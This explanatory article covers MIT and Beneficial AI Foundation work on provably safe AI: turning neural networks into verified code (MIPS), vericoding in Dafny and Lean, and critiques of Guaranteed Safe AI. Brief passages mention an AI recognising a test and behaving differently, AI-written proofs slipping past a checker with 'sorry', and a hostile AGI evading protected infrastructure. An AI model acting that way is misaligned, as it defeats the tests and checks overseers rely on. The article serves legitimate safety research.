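# MIT research on turning neural networks into verifiable code, and what it shows about provable AI safety

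## The MIT research programme and the ideas it relies on

Formal verification uses machine-checkable proofs to show that a program meets a precise mathematical specification. Engineers have long applied it to chip designs and a small amount of critical software. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the physicist Max Tegmark, wants to bring it to artificial intelligence. The group plans to train a neural network on a task, work out what the network has learned, rewrite that as ordinary code, and then prove properties of the code. Tegmark argues that this could lead to provably safe AI, meaning AI whose safety, as formally defined, is established by proof and not only by testing.

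### Who does the work

Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology before he turned to machine learning. On the Future of Life Institute's website, he describes his group as using tools from physics and information theory to make black-box networks more understandable, for example by automatically discovering symbolic formulas and hidden symmetries. The group's newer work has two strands, and Tegmark's entry in ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists 2025 papers in both. Several study the insides of language models with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal signals into parts that people can try to name. Another, DafnyBench, is a benchmark for formal software verification.

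The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) also works on the verification strand of this research. Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* names Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, as the foundation's co-founders. A BAIF job notice describes its core idea as replacing untrusted neural networks with AI-written verified code that would carry the algorithms and knowledge machine learning has found. Researchers from BAIF and MIT wrote *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) together. Eight of its thirteen authors list BAIF as their affiliation and five, including Tegmark, list MIT. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) lists sixteen outside collaborators from universities and companies. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that BAIF and the Lean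 FRO, which develops the Lean language, jointly announced a project to verify the Signal messaging system.

Tegmark also founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit with policy staff for the United States, the European Union, Britain and the United Nations. SCAI's *Max Tegmark* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government site, calls him its president, but FLI's *Our people* page now lists him as founder and chair, with Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary. Tegmark makes the public case for provably safe AI, directs the laboratory that produces much of the evidence, and co-founded the foundation that employs many of the researchers who wrote it. These ties are a reason to look closely at choices that no checker covers, such as which tasks go into a benchmark, but not to doubt a proof, since anyone can run it through a checker.

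### How a network holds an algorithm

Take a task small enough to follow by hand: a function that receives a list of numbers and returns the largest. In Python a programmer might write:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function stores the first number, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one.

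A neural network can do the same job without anyone writing those lines. It performs a long calculation in simple steps, multiplying the input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adding up the products, and passing each sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

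A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. For the list task one number is enough. Write *h* for the hidden state, *x* for the next item in the list, and *R* for the function that turns negatives into zero. Then the rule

new *h* = *h* + *R*(*x* − *h*)

keeps track of the largest number. If *h* is 3 and the next item is 7, *R*(4) is 4 and the new state is 7. If the next item is 2, *R*(−1) is 0 and the state stays at 3. The weights are 1 on *x* and −1 on *h*, and the hidden state plays the part of `best` in the Python code.

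Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, instead process all the items of their input together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the items themselves. A transformer could solve the list task by giving nearly all the attention at the last position to the largest number and copying that number to the output.

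Mechanistic interpretability means examining a trained network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) to work out which computation it performs. This takes a minute for the hand-made network above, but trained networks are rarely so tidy. The running maximum might be spread across forty hidden numbers and the comparison across several hundred weights, all unlabelled.

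Program synthesis means automatically producing a program from examples or from a description of what it must do. The MIT group combines it with mechanistic interpretability in a method called MIPS. Lad (2024) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* that MIPS turns a recurrent network into a finite state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states and a table of which state follows which) and then into Python. Converting what a network has learned into a program that can run in its place is called extraction. In their manifesto *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest a way to test extraction methods. A researcher would train a network on the inputs and outputs of a known sorting algorithm, give the method only the network, and check whether it recovers that algorithm or an equivalent one.

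### What a proof adds to a thousand passed tests

A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a program must do. For the list function, given a list that is not empty, it has two parts:

- the result is an element of the list;
- no element of the list is greater than the result.

Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returned the first item would satisfy the first condition, and one that returned a number larger than any in the list would satisfy the second.

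Suppose the programmer had written `best = 0` instead of `best = xs[0]`. The function would give the right answer for any list containing a number that is zero or more, but for the list −5, −2 it would return 0. Suppose a tester then ran it on a thousand lists, each of twenty whole numbers drawn at random from −100 to 100. The chance that any of those lists contained only negative numbers is below one in a thousand, so the faulty function would almost certainly pass every test. Bursuc and colleagues note that testing also missed the bug that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket, and that a security hole in the Bash shell went unnoticed for 25 years.

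A proof covers every possible list. In the correct function, `best` starts as the first item, so before the loop begins, `best` is in the list and no item read so far exceeds it. Each step of the loop keeps both facts true. If the new item is larger than `best`, it becomes `best`, and it is in the list and exceeds every earlier item. Otherwise, `best` stays the same and both facts still hold. When the loop ends, it has read the whole list, so `best` is in the list and no item exceeds it, which is exactly the specification. For the faulty function, the proof fails at the first step because `best` starts at 0, which may not be in the list.

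Formal verification means writing such an argument in a language that a machine can follow and running it through a proof checker, a program that accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Checkers can be short, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. The source of a proof therefore doesn't need to be trusted, and may be a person, a search program or an AI system that nobody understands. Software that comes with a checkable proof is called proof-carrying code.

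The MIT and BAIF work uses three languages for the purpose. Dafny is a programming language with room for specifications inside the program itself, and the list function in it reads:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
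    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the condition on the input, and the `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines state facts that the proof uses and that hold before and after each pass through the loop. Dafny turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, a general-purpose program that searches for a proof. If the solver fails, the user adds hints, such as the invariants above. Verus works in much the same way for programs in Rust, a language common in fast low-level software.

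Lean leaves more of the proof to the person or AI writing it than Dafny does. The program is a definition, and its correctness is a separate theorem, proved with commands called tactics. One tactic might start an induction on the list, another might split the proof into the case where the new item is larger and the case where it isn't, and others might close each case with a known fact about inequalities. After each command, Lean shows what remains to prove. This usually takes more work than using Dafny, but Lean can express almost any mathematics. Lean users also rely on a small core program to check the finished proof, whereas Dafny users have to trust the translation into formulas and the solver, which are much larger.

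### The network, the extracted program and fresh code

Someone who wants a guarantee about an AI system can try to prove something about the trained network itself, about a program extracted from it, or about new code that an AI writes to a specification. The three approaches give quite different guarantees, as the list example can show.

Training on lists of positive whole numbers might leave the small recurrent network slightly off, with a weight of 0.98 on *x* where it should be 1. The hidden state starts at 0 and ends at 0.98 times the largest number, and the user rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If the largest number is 24, the final state is 23.52, which rounds to 24. If it is 26, the final state is 25.48, which rounds to 25 instead of 26.

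One can prove directly that this network always returns the largest of its inputs when they are positive whole numbers up to 24. The proof applies to the system people run, with no program in between, though the arithmetic in the proof may not match the arithmetic on the chip, which also rounds. The guarantee is narrow, and it was easy to prove only because the network has a single hidden number. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the inner workings of language models to be too messy for this approach, so they want to deploy code instead of networks.

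Extraction from the same network would produce a program, perhaps the Python function above. That function meets its specification on every list, but the network doesn't, so the proof about the Python has no bearing on what the network does with 26. If the program replaces the network, the mismatch is harmless, and here an improvement. If the network stays in service and the program serves as an explanation of it, the guarantee also requires that the two agree on all inputs. A thousand matching outputs are no better evidence of that than a thousand passed tests are of a program's correctness. A very faithful extraction would also be useful, because it would copy the network's starting value of 0. The attempt to prove the program correct for all lists would then fail on lists of negative numbers and expose the flaw.

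Code written from scratch has no network to match, so its correctness depends almost entirely on the specification. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes a process in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark and his colleagues call this vericoding, and language models can already do it for many benchmark tasks. The specification is easy to write for a program that finds the largest number in a list, but nobody has a formal specification of a good translation from French. Tegmark and Omohundro note that machine-learned translators outperform anything people know how to code. To write such a program from scratch, an AI would need both the knowledge and the ability to put it into code. Extraction is meant for cases where the AI has the knowledge but can't express it in code.

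The specification must capture what people want, whichever object one verifies. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their machine-translated specifications by hand, they found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. A real theorem can have the same weakness. According to *Signal Shot pre launch*, an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite, and then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, at every compression level, for data under a gibibyte. This proof shows far more about correctness than the tests could, but the theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged.

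The proof must also be complete and apply to the code that runs. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so Bursuc and colleagues screen AI-written answers for that and other ways of getting past the checker. For existing Rust software, the foundation first translates the code to Lean and proves theorems about the translation, so the translator must be trusted, along with the compiler and the hardware. According to Tegmark, the foundation's tools flag every `sorry` and every unproved assumption and give a reason for each, so that a reader can see what the verification leaves out.

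The hardest step is connecting the specification to the real world. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, grants that specifications are easy to write for a program that searches for theorems or plays chess, because its whole environment is logical. For a program that acts in the real world, the post expresses doubt that anyone knows how to specify that it must not kill people, or even how to make a formal symbol refer to a person. Tegmark and Omohundro leave such broad requirements for later and propose starting with narrower ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That condition is far easier to state, but someone still has to decide what counts as getting in, and it would not exclude a thief who found the password written down.

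## The claim that provable safety is within reach, and the argument for it

In their 2023 manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro predict that engineers will soon be able to build AI systems that provably satisfy requirements people set. They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Experiments can test the engineering prediction piece by piece, while the second claim rests mainly on a theorem of logic.

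### From a trained network to code with a proof

Producing proof-carrying code for a task requires discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing a program, and proving that the program meets the specification. People have traditionally done all of this. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using machine learning to discover the algorithm and keeping people in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice missing requirements. Writing the program and the proof is the hard part. Programmers have done both for an operating-system kernel called seL4, but it took enormous effort, and the plan depends on AI doing such work quickly and on a large scale.

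The argument for then discarding the network is that it helps with learning but isn't needed to run the result. Training can improve a network in small steps because the error changes smoothly with the weights, which shows how to adjust them. Program text can't be improved this way, because changing one character of a Python function usually breaks it, and the roughly 10^198 possible strings of 100 printable characters are too many to search. Once training ends, smoothness is no longer needed. The network is then one way to organise a large parallel calculation, and ordinary code can run in parallel on the same chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect verified code to perform as well as the network it replaces, and perhaps better.

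Their evidence for this is thin. They point out that networks do worse than older methods at basic tasks such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions, but those tasks are far simpler than translating French. A program can reproduce a network exactly by carrying out the same multiplications and additions, but it would be as hard to verify as the network. The plan requires a program structured enough for us to prove that it is safe, and nobody has shown that everything useful a network learns can be written that way.

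In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts, with only a small part storing algorithms. Researchers could then move the facts into a database and prove things about the rest. That would make the problem much smaller, but it would leave the facts unproved, and whether medical advice is dangerous depends on the facts at least as much as on the reasoning.

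Tegmark and Omohundro were most hopeful about using AI to find proofs. Checking a proof takes little computation, so a machine can try many candidates and keep whichever one passes, much as game-playing systems search through possible moves. They noted that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022.

They also argued that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. Suppose a proof is a string of 0s and 1s and the search tries every string. For a 40-symbol proof, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. If someone can divide the goal into two subgoals with 20-symbol proofs, the search needs at most 2^20 + 2^20, or about 2.1 million, attempts. At a million attempts a second, that takes about two seconds instead of nearly thirteen days. In general, 2^n + 2^n attempts replace 2^(2n), and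 the speedup doubles each time *n* grows by one.

Splitting the search reduces the work only if the searcher can find a good halfway point. A wrong guess can waste 2.1 million attempts, but in this example splitting still beats the direct search if it takes fewer than about 524,000 guesses. Tegmark and Omohundro expect good guesses because competent programmers already have a rough argument for why their code works and build large programs out of small functions that can be verified separately. A language model can propose the outline of such an argument. This reasoning helps much less with a program extracted from a tangled network than with code somebody designed, because nobody has a rough argument for why the extracted program works.

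One way for an AI to produce the program is to write the code directly, as coding models already do. Human brains are black boxes too, but a person can write down how objects fall under gravity. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so an AI might need to be at least at the level of AGI before it could turn all of its black-box knowledge into code. In that case, the safety method would become available only after the system it was meant to make safe had been built.

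The other way is to have a second AI study the first one's weights and activations and rewrite what it finds as code, so the first AI doesn't need to understand itself. Tegmark's example in the 2023 talk was a small recurrent network that had learned to add binary numbers. His group converted it to Python automatically, in early work on MIPS, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. But the messiness that led Tegmark and Omohundro to give up on verifying language models directly also makes it hard for a human or a machine to extract a clean program from one.

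Verified code doesn't protect anyone if people can still run unverified code, so the plan also includes hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that won't run code without a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones that check a proof before they act. An AI that nobody understands could still propose actions, but it would have to attach a proof that each one obeys the rules. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI. They acknowledge that some components don't exist yet.

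### Gödel's theorem and the "only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that humanity has no alternative to provable safety, using the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful, hostile AI may well find that way.

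They are right that a property with no proof can be violated if the machine is finite and exactly described, and this can be shown without Gödel. For example, an electronic lock with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, some of which we can call bad. We can list every state the lock can reach from its starting state in one step, then in two steps, and so on, until the list stops growing after at most 1,023 rounds. If the list contains no bad state, it proves that the lock is safe; otherwise, the path to a bad state is an attack.

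But the list of states can be impractically long. The number of states doubles with every bit of memory, so a device with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many proofs are much shorter because they exploit some regularity, as the loop invariants did for the list function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof. Complexity theorists expect that some safe machines with short descriptions have no safety proof of manageable length. This would follow from the widely believed but unproved conjecture that the problem classes NP and PSPACE differ. So failing to find a proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

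An attack can also exist and be useless. Suppose a computer admits anyone who types the right 256-bit key. Nobody can prove that a stranger without the key will never get in, because the stranger might guess it. The chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 10^77, and if the key is random and nothing leaks, greater intelligence doesn't improve the odds. The sensible specification is a limit on the probability of a break-in. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such limits among the problems they want researchers to solve, but in their argument from Gödel they treat every system without an absolute proof as open to attack.

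In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's critical post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro responded to the worry that proofs would be intractable. He said engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that the proofs are easy. This is a good answer for new software and hardware, but it doesn't help with a trained network, whose internal structure nobody designed.

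The theorem also doesn't establish whether the formal description matches the device. A real chip heats up, leaks electrical signals and occasionally flips a bit when a stray particle hits it, and somebody can bribe its operator. Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and call for a method of bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation. Such a bound has to come from physics and measurement.

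### The extractable-knowledge conjecture

The argument depends on how an AI's ability to write down what it knows grows as it approaches AGI. In November 2025, Tegmark conjectured that the fraction of a neural network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He observed that cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python and other languages. On this view, an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at analyzing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

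Tegmark gave no experiment in support, and his comparison with cats is weak evidence. People are far more intelligent than cats, yet nobody can write down how they recognise a friend's face. Programmers got computers to recognise faces by training networks on photographs. Tegmark also used the example of a rocket. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly one to the space station, people would ask him to code it. They would then verify the code and would not need him on board. This example suits the argument unusually well, because engineers can state precisely where the rocket should end up.

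The conjecture is testable, though. A researcher could choose a set of tasks, measure how well a model does them directly, and then ask the same model to write a program for each task with no neural network inside it. If guessing gets 50% on some task, the model gets 90% and its program gets 70%, the program has captured half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researcher would repeat this with models of increasing ability and see whether the captured share rises. The tasks should include ones that people can't already program, since otherwise the model may just reproduce a textbook algorithm from its training data. The researcher would also need to limit the program's length, to stop a model from writing out a huge table of answers.

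The conjecture is about the fraction of a model's skills that can be turned into code, so a finding that newer models write better programs would not be enough to confirm it. For example, a model might be able to turn 30 of its 100 skills into code, while its successor can turn 80 of its 400. The successor exports more skills, but the share falls from 30% to 20%, and the number of skills that exist only inside the network rises from 70 to 320. A program that captures a skill also needs a specification before anyone can prove it safe.

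### What Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute have asked for

In the December 2023 talk, Tegmark said that AGI should be illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this with the rule against selling drugs without figures on their side effects. He said the binary-addition example made the policy easier to defend because it suggested that such proofs were not impossible.

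The institute he founded, the Future of Life Institute, came to formal verification gradually. Its April 2023 report, *Policymaking In The Pause*, groups its recommendations under seven headings, including outside audits, access to computing power and liability for harm. None of the headings mentions formal verification. In February 2025, the institute proposed safety standards that include it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The proposal sorts AI systems into tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, with stricter standards for higher tiers.

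| Tier | Systems | What a company needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Official certification of a formal proof covering cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch and resistance to misuse |
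| 4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | A ban applies until countries agree to lift it |

The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2. It cited nuclear power in the United States as a precedent for that tier, because a company there has to provide a study that estimates the annual risk of a meltdown at below one in a million.

The institute was much more guarded about whether anyone could meet the tier 3 standard. It wrote that it "may soon be possible" for AI systems to write formally verifiable code that implements what networks have learned, and in the same document it said that nobody knows how to control AGI. It cited Tegmark and Omohundro for the first claim, so its statement is not independent support for theirs.

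A government could reasonably demand a proof of safety without believing that any company can supply one. If none could, the tier 3 rule would work as a ban on AGI, which would suit an organisation that wants companies to build controllable tools instead. Doubts about feasibility are therefore not an objection to the rule itself. The analogy with drugs and reactors supports requiring evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can formally prove an AGI is safe. Regulators accept statistical evidence for drugs, and manufacturers know how to collect it.

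### A framework that leaves the network in place

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, makes a broader proposal with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an autopilot, the world model might describe how the aircraft responds to its controls and to wind. The specification might set a minimum distance from other aircraft, and the verifier might prove that the probability of coming closer than that is below some figure.

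The guarantee can be a proof, but it can also be a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a true limit as the computer spends more time on it. The verifier can check each output without anyone having to convert the network to code or understand how it works.

The argument for provable safety is that testing depends on assumptions that may stop holding. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

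A world model also rests on assumptions, and the paper gives a formula for how much they weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. If each step lasts a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. Finding ε still requires testing and measurement.

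### Who can write down what harm is?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of an opaque network. Engineers could also choose something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises against that measure may find cases where it fails to track harm.

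Dickson adds the case of misinformation, where even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. A commenter under his post made a similar point about pure software. One can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is unclear how one would specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of normal-looking requests. The proof would have to account for every other system on the internet that the program might contact.

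*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, argues for specifying less. Engineers can define the conditions a particular system must stay within, such as the known limits of an electricity grid, without trying to define everything that people value. They can also pair an advanced controller with a simple backup, and prove only that the backup could still return the system to safety if it took over in the next step or two. Ammann adds that people can read and dispute a formal specification, which is harder with the vaguer instructions that companies use to shape chatbots.

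These are good engineering ideas, but Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro said his own focus was on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Another participant thought this was a useful supplement but at best a partial solution, since a hostile AGI could build its own facilities outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

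### Modelling the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has reduced the physical world to such a system. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a transistor wouldn't break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

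Dickson considers biology harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that won't make a sequence without a proof that it is safe. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would mean simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

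Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature is useful if the limit holds, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring in the LessWrong discussion. One can simulate its motion moment by moment, but one can also prove that its total energy stays constant, which limits how far it can ever move.

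For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein the virus makes can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus won't infect people, and nobody needs to simulate a body. Because the check is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only infection, so it wouldn't catch another harm Dickson mentions, which comes from DNA that somebody inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

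Omohundro makes a simpler proposal in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This looks achievable, at least for the software. It would also remove most of the biology from the proof, because the board would decide which sequences count as safe.

Omohundro also uses the example of bridges. Engineers build them with great confidence from established rules, and an AI could prove in Lean that a new design follows those rules, which would save someone from checking it by hand. But engineers trust the rules because of experience with bridges, including failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers have no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, and the people worried about such systems don't want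 to acquire that record through similar failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a dangerous AI would itself need to carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they reason, it must be predictable enough for a good world model. I find no support for this symmetry in the framework's mathematics, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a backup system when they disagree.

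Part of the dispute is about how much advocates promised. Dickson criticises them for claiming failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, a commenter on the post, correctly objected that the 2024 framework allows for some probability of harm and aims to quantify it. But Tegmark told his audience in 2023 that by "provable" he meant that harm would be impossible under the laws of physics, so Dickson didn't invent the stronger claim.

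### Whether verified code can compete

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library called Hypothesis, raised different objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, which is one reason both want proofs about something other than the model itself. Omohundro wants a "gatekeeper", a simple program that stands between an AI and the world and lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof.

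Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy to use code where it can, but he expects that some tasks will still require a network, and those need some other kind of safety work. The same concern applies to the 320 skills left inside the network in the example above. Omohundro replies that people can keep the networks, provided that each one accepts only formal problems and returns only answers with proofs.

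That would make the networks safer but much less useful, since most of what people ask of them has no formal statement. A commenter under Ammann's post asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work would qualify. Someone else, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

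A third commenter thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and projects were under way. Some of the money for these projects comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. In its plan for the research, ARIA proposes early trials in areas such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. It expects scientists to agree that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is a viable line of research if these trials succeed, so it treats viability as something the programme has yet to establish.

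Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he sees little sign that it will help with world models and specifications before it becomes dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write the models, as they already help programmers write code, and cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on a benchmark of mathematical proofs. That rise is evidence that AI can help with proofs, which Dickson already accepts.

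### Four claims that need different evidence

"Provable safety is within reach" combines several claims, and some are much better supported than others.

1. People can trust a valid proof whoever or whatever found it. This is well established. It requires a sound checker and a proof with no gaps, and it covers only what the specification says.

2. AI can write verified code to a given specification. Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models succeeded on 82% of benchmark tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean, so this is already true of many small programs. How far it extends to large software in daily use is a separate matter, which the Signal project is testing.

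3. People or AI systems can extract learned algorithms as code. The binary-addition network shows that this is possible for a tiny network and an algorithm that people already knew. For abilities that nobody can program by hand, which are the reason for wanting extraction, the case so far consists of Tegmark's conjecture and hopes for interpretability.

4. People can specify the safety properties that matter, and prove them, for systems as capable as frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). There is no example of this. The nearest thing on offer is a gatekeeper that provably blocks certain actions, such as making a DNA sequence that isn't on a list, while the model behind it remains unverified. Better proof-writing would make gatekeepers cheaper to build. It wouldn't tell anyone how to define harm, or how far a world model is from the world.

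## Turning small recurrent networks into Python programs

The binary adder in Tegmark's 2023 talk was an early product of MIPS, which his group published the following year. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 62 small tasks, each turning one or two lists of numbers into a new list. A person supplies examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the software trains a recurrent network, simplifies it and writes a Python program that does the same job, without anyone inspecting the weights. The journal *Entropy* published a revised version of the paper in December 2024, with the same results and a more cautious account of their purpose.

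### Finding the smallest network that works

The network has two parts. An update function *f* combines the old hidden state with the next input to give the new hidden state, and an output function *g* turns the hidden state into an answer:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

Both functions are small networks of one to three layers.

Small networks should be easier to analyze, so MIPS looks for the smallest one that can do the task. Five numbers set the size: the length of the hidden state (1 to 128), and the width (1 to 256) and depth (1 to 3) of both *f* and *g*. MIPS orders the 75,497,472 combinations with shallow functions first, then short hidden states, then narrow layers. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting weights. If none of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, MIPS jumps about 19% further along the list,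 so about 40 jumps cover the whole range. Once a size works, MIPS searches backwards for the earliest size that also works.

The search order puts a short hidden state ahead of a narrow layer, which has some strange effects. For the parity of the last two bits (whether their sum is odd), the search found a network with one hidden number and an update layer 229 units wide. For the parity of the last three bits, it found a network with two hidden numbers and a layer only 5 units wide. A second hidden number would almost certainly have made the first network smaller overall.

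### Undoing the network's arbitrary choices

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same thing. Take the task of adding the last two items in a list. A tidy network would keep the current item as *p* and the previous item as *q*:

new *p* = *x*, new *q* = *p*, output = *p* + *q*

Training could just as well produce this:

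new *r* = 2*r* − *s* + *x*, new *s* = 4*r* − 2*s* + *x*, output = *r*

Both networks start from zero and, given the list 5, 7, 2, output 5, 12, 9. The second is the first rewritten with new variables, *r* = *p* + *q* and *s* = *p* + 2*q*.

Reversibly mixing a network's hidden numbers can change its weights without changing its outputs. Suppose the network updates its hidden numbers *h* to *Wh* + *Vx* + *b*, where *x* is the input, *W* and *V* are tables of weights and *b* is a list of constants, and the output function starts by computing *Uh* + *c*. For any invertible matrix *A*, one can replace *h* by *Ah*, *W* by *AWA*⁻¹, *V* by *AV*, *b* by *Ab* and *U* by *UA*⁻¹, and every output stays the same. Because of this symmetry, MIPS can choose whichever *A* makes the network easiest to read.

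MIPS makes the choice with five "normalizers", always in the same order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden numbers so that they vary by the same amount in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step more accurate.
2. Jordan normal form chooses the mixture that brings *W* as close as possible to a diagonal table, in which each hidden number depends only on its own previous value.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains. Some mixtures leave *W* as it is but still simplify *V*, through which the input enters.
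4. De-biasing finds constants that never carry over to the next step and moves them into the output function.
5. Quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that whole number.

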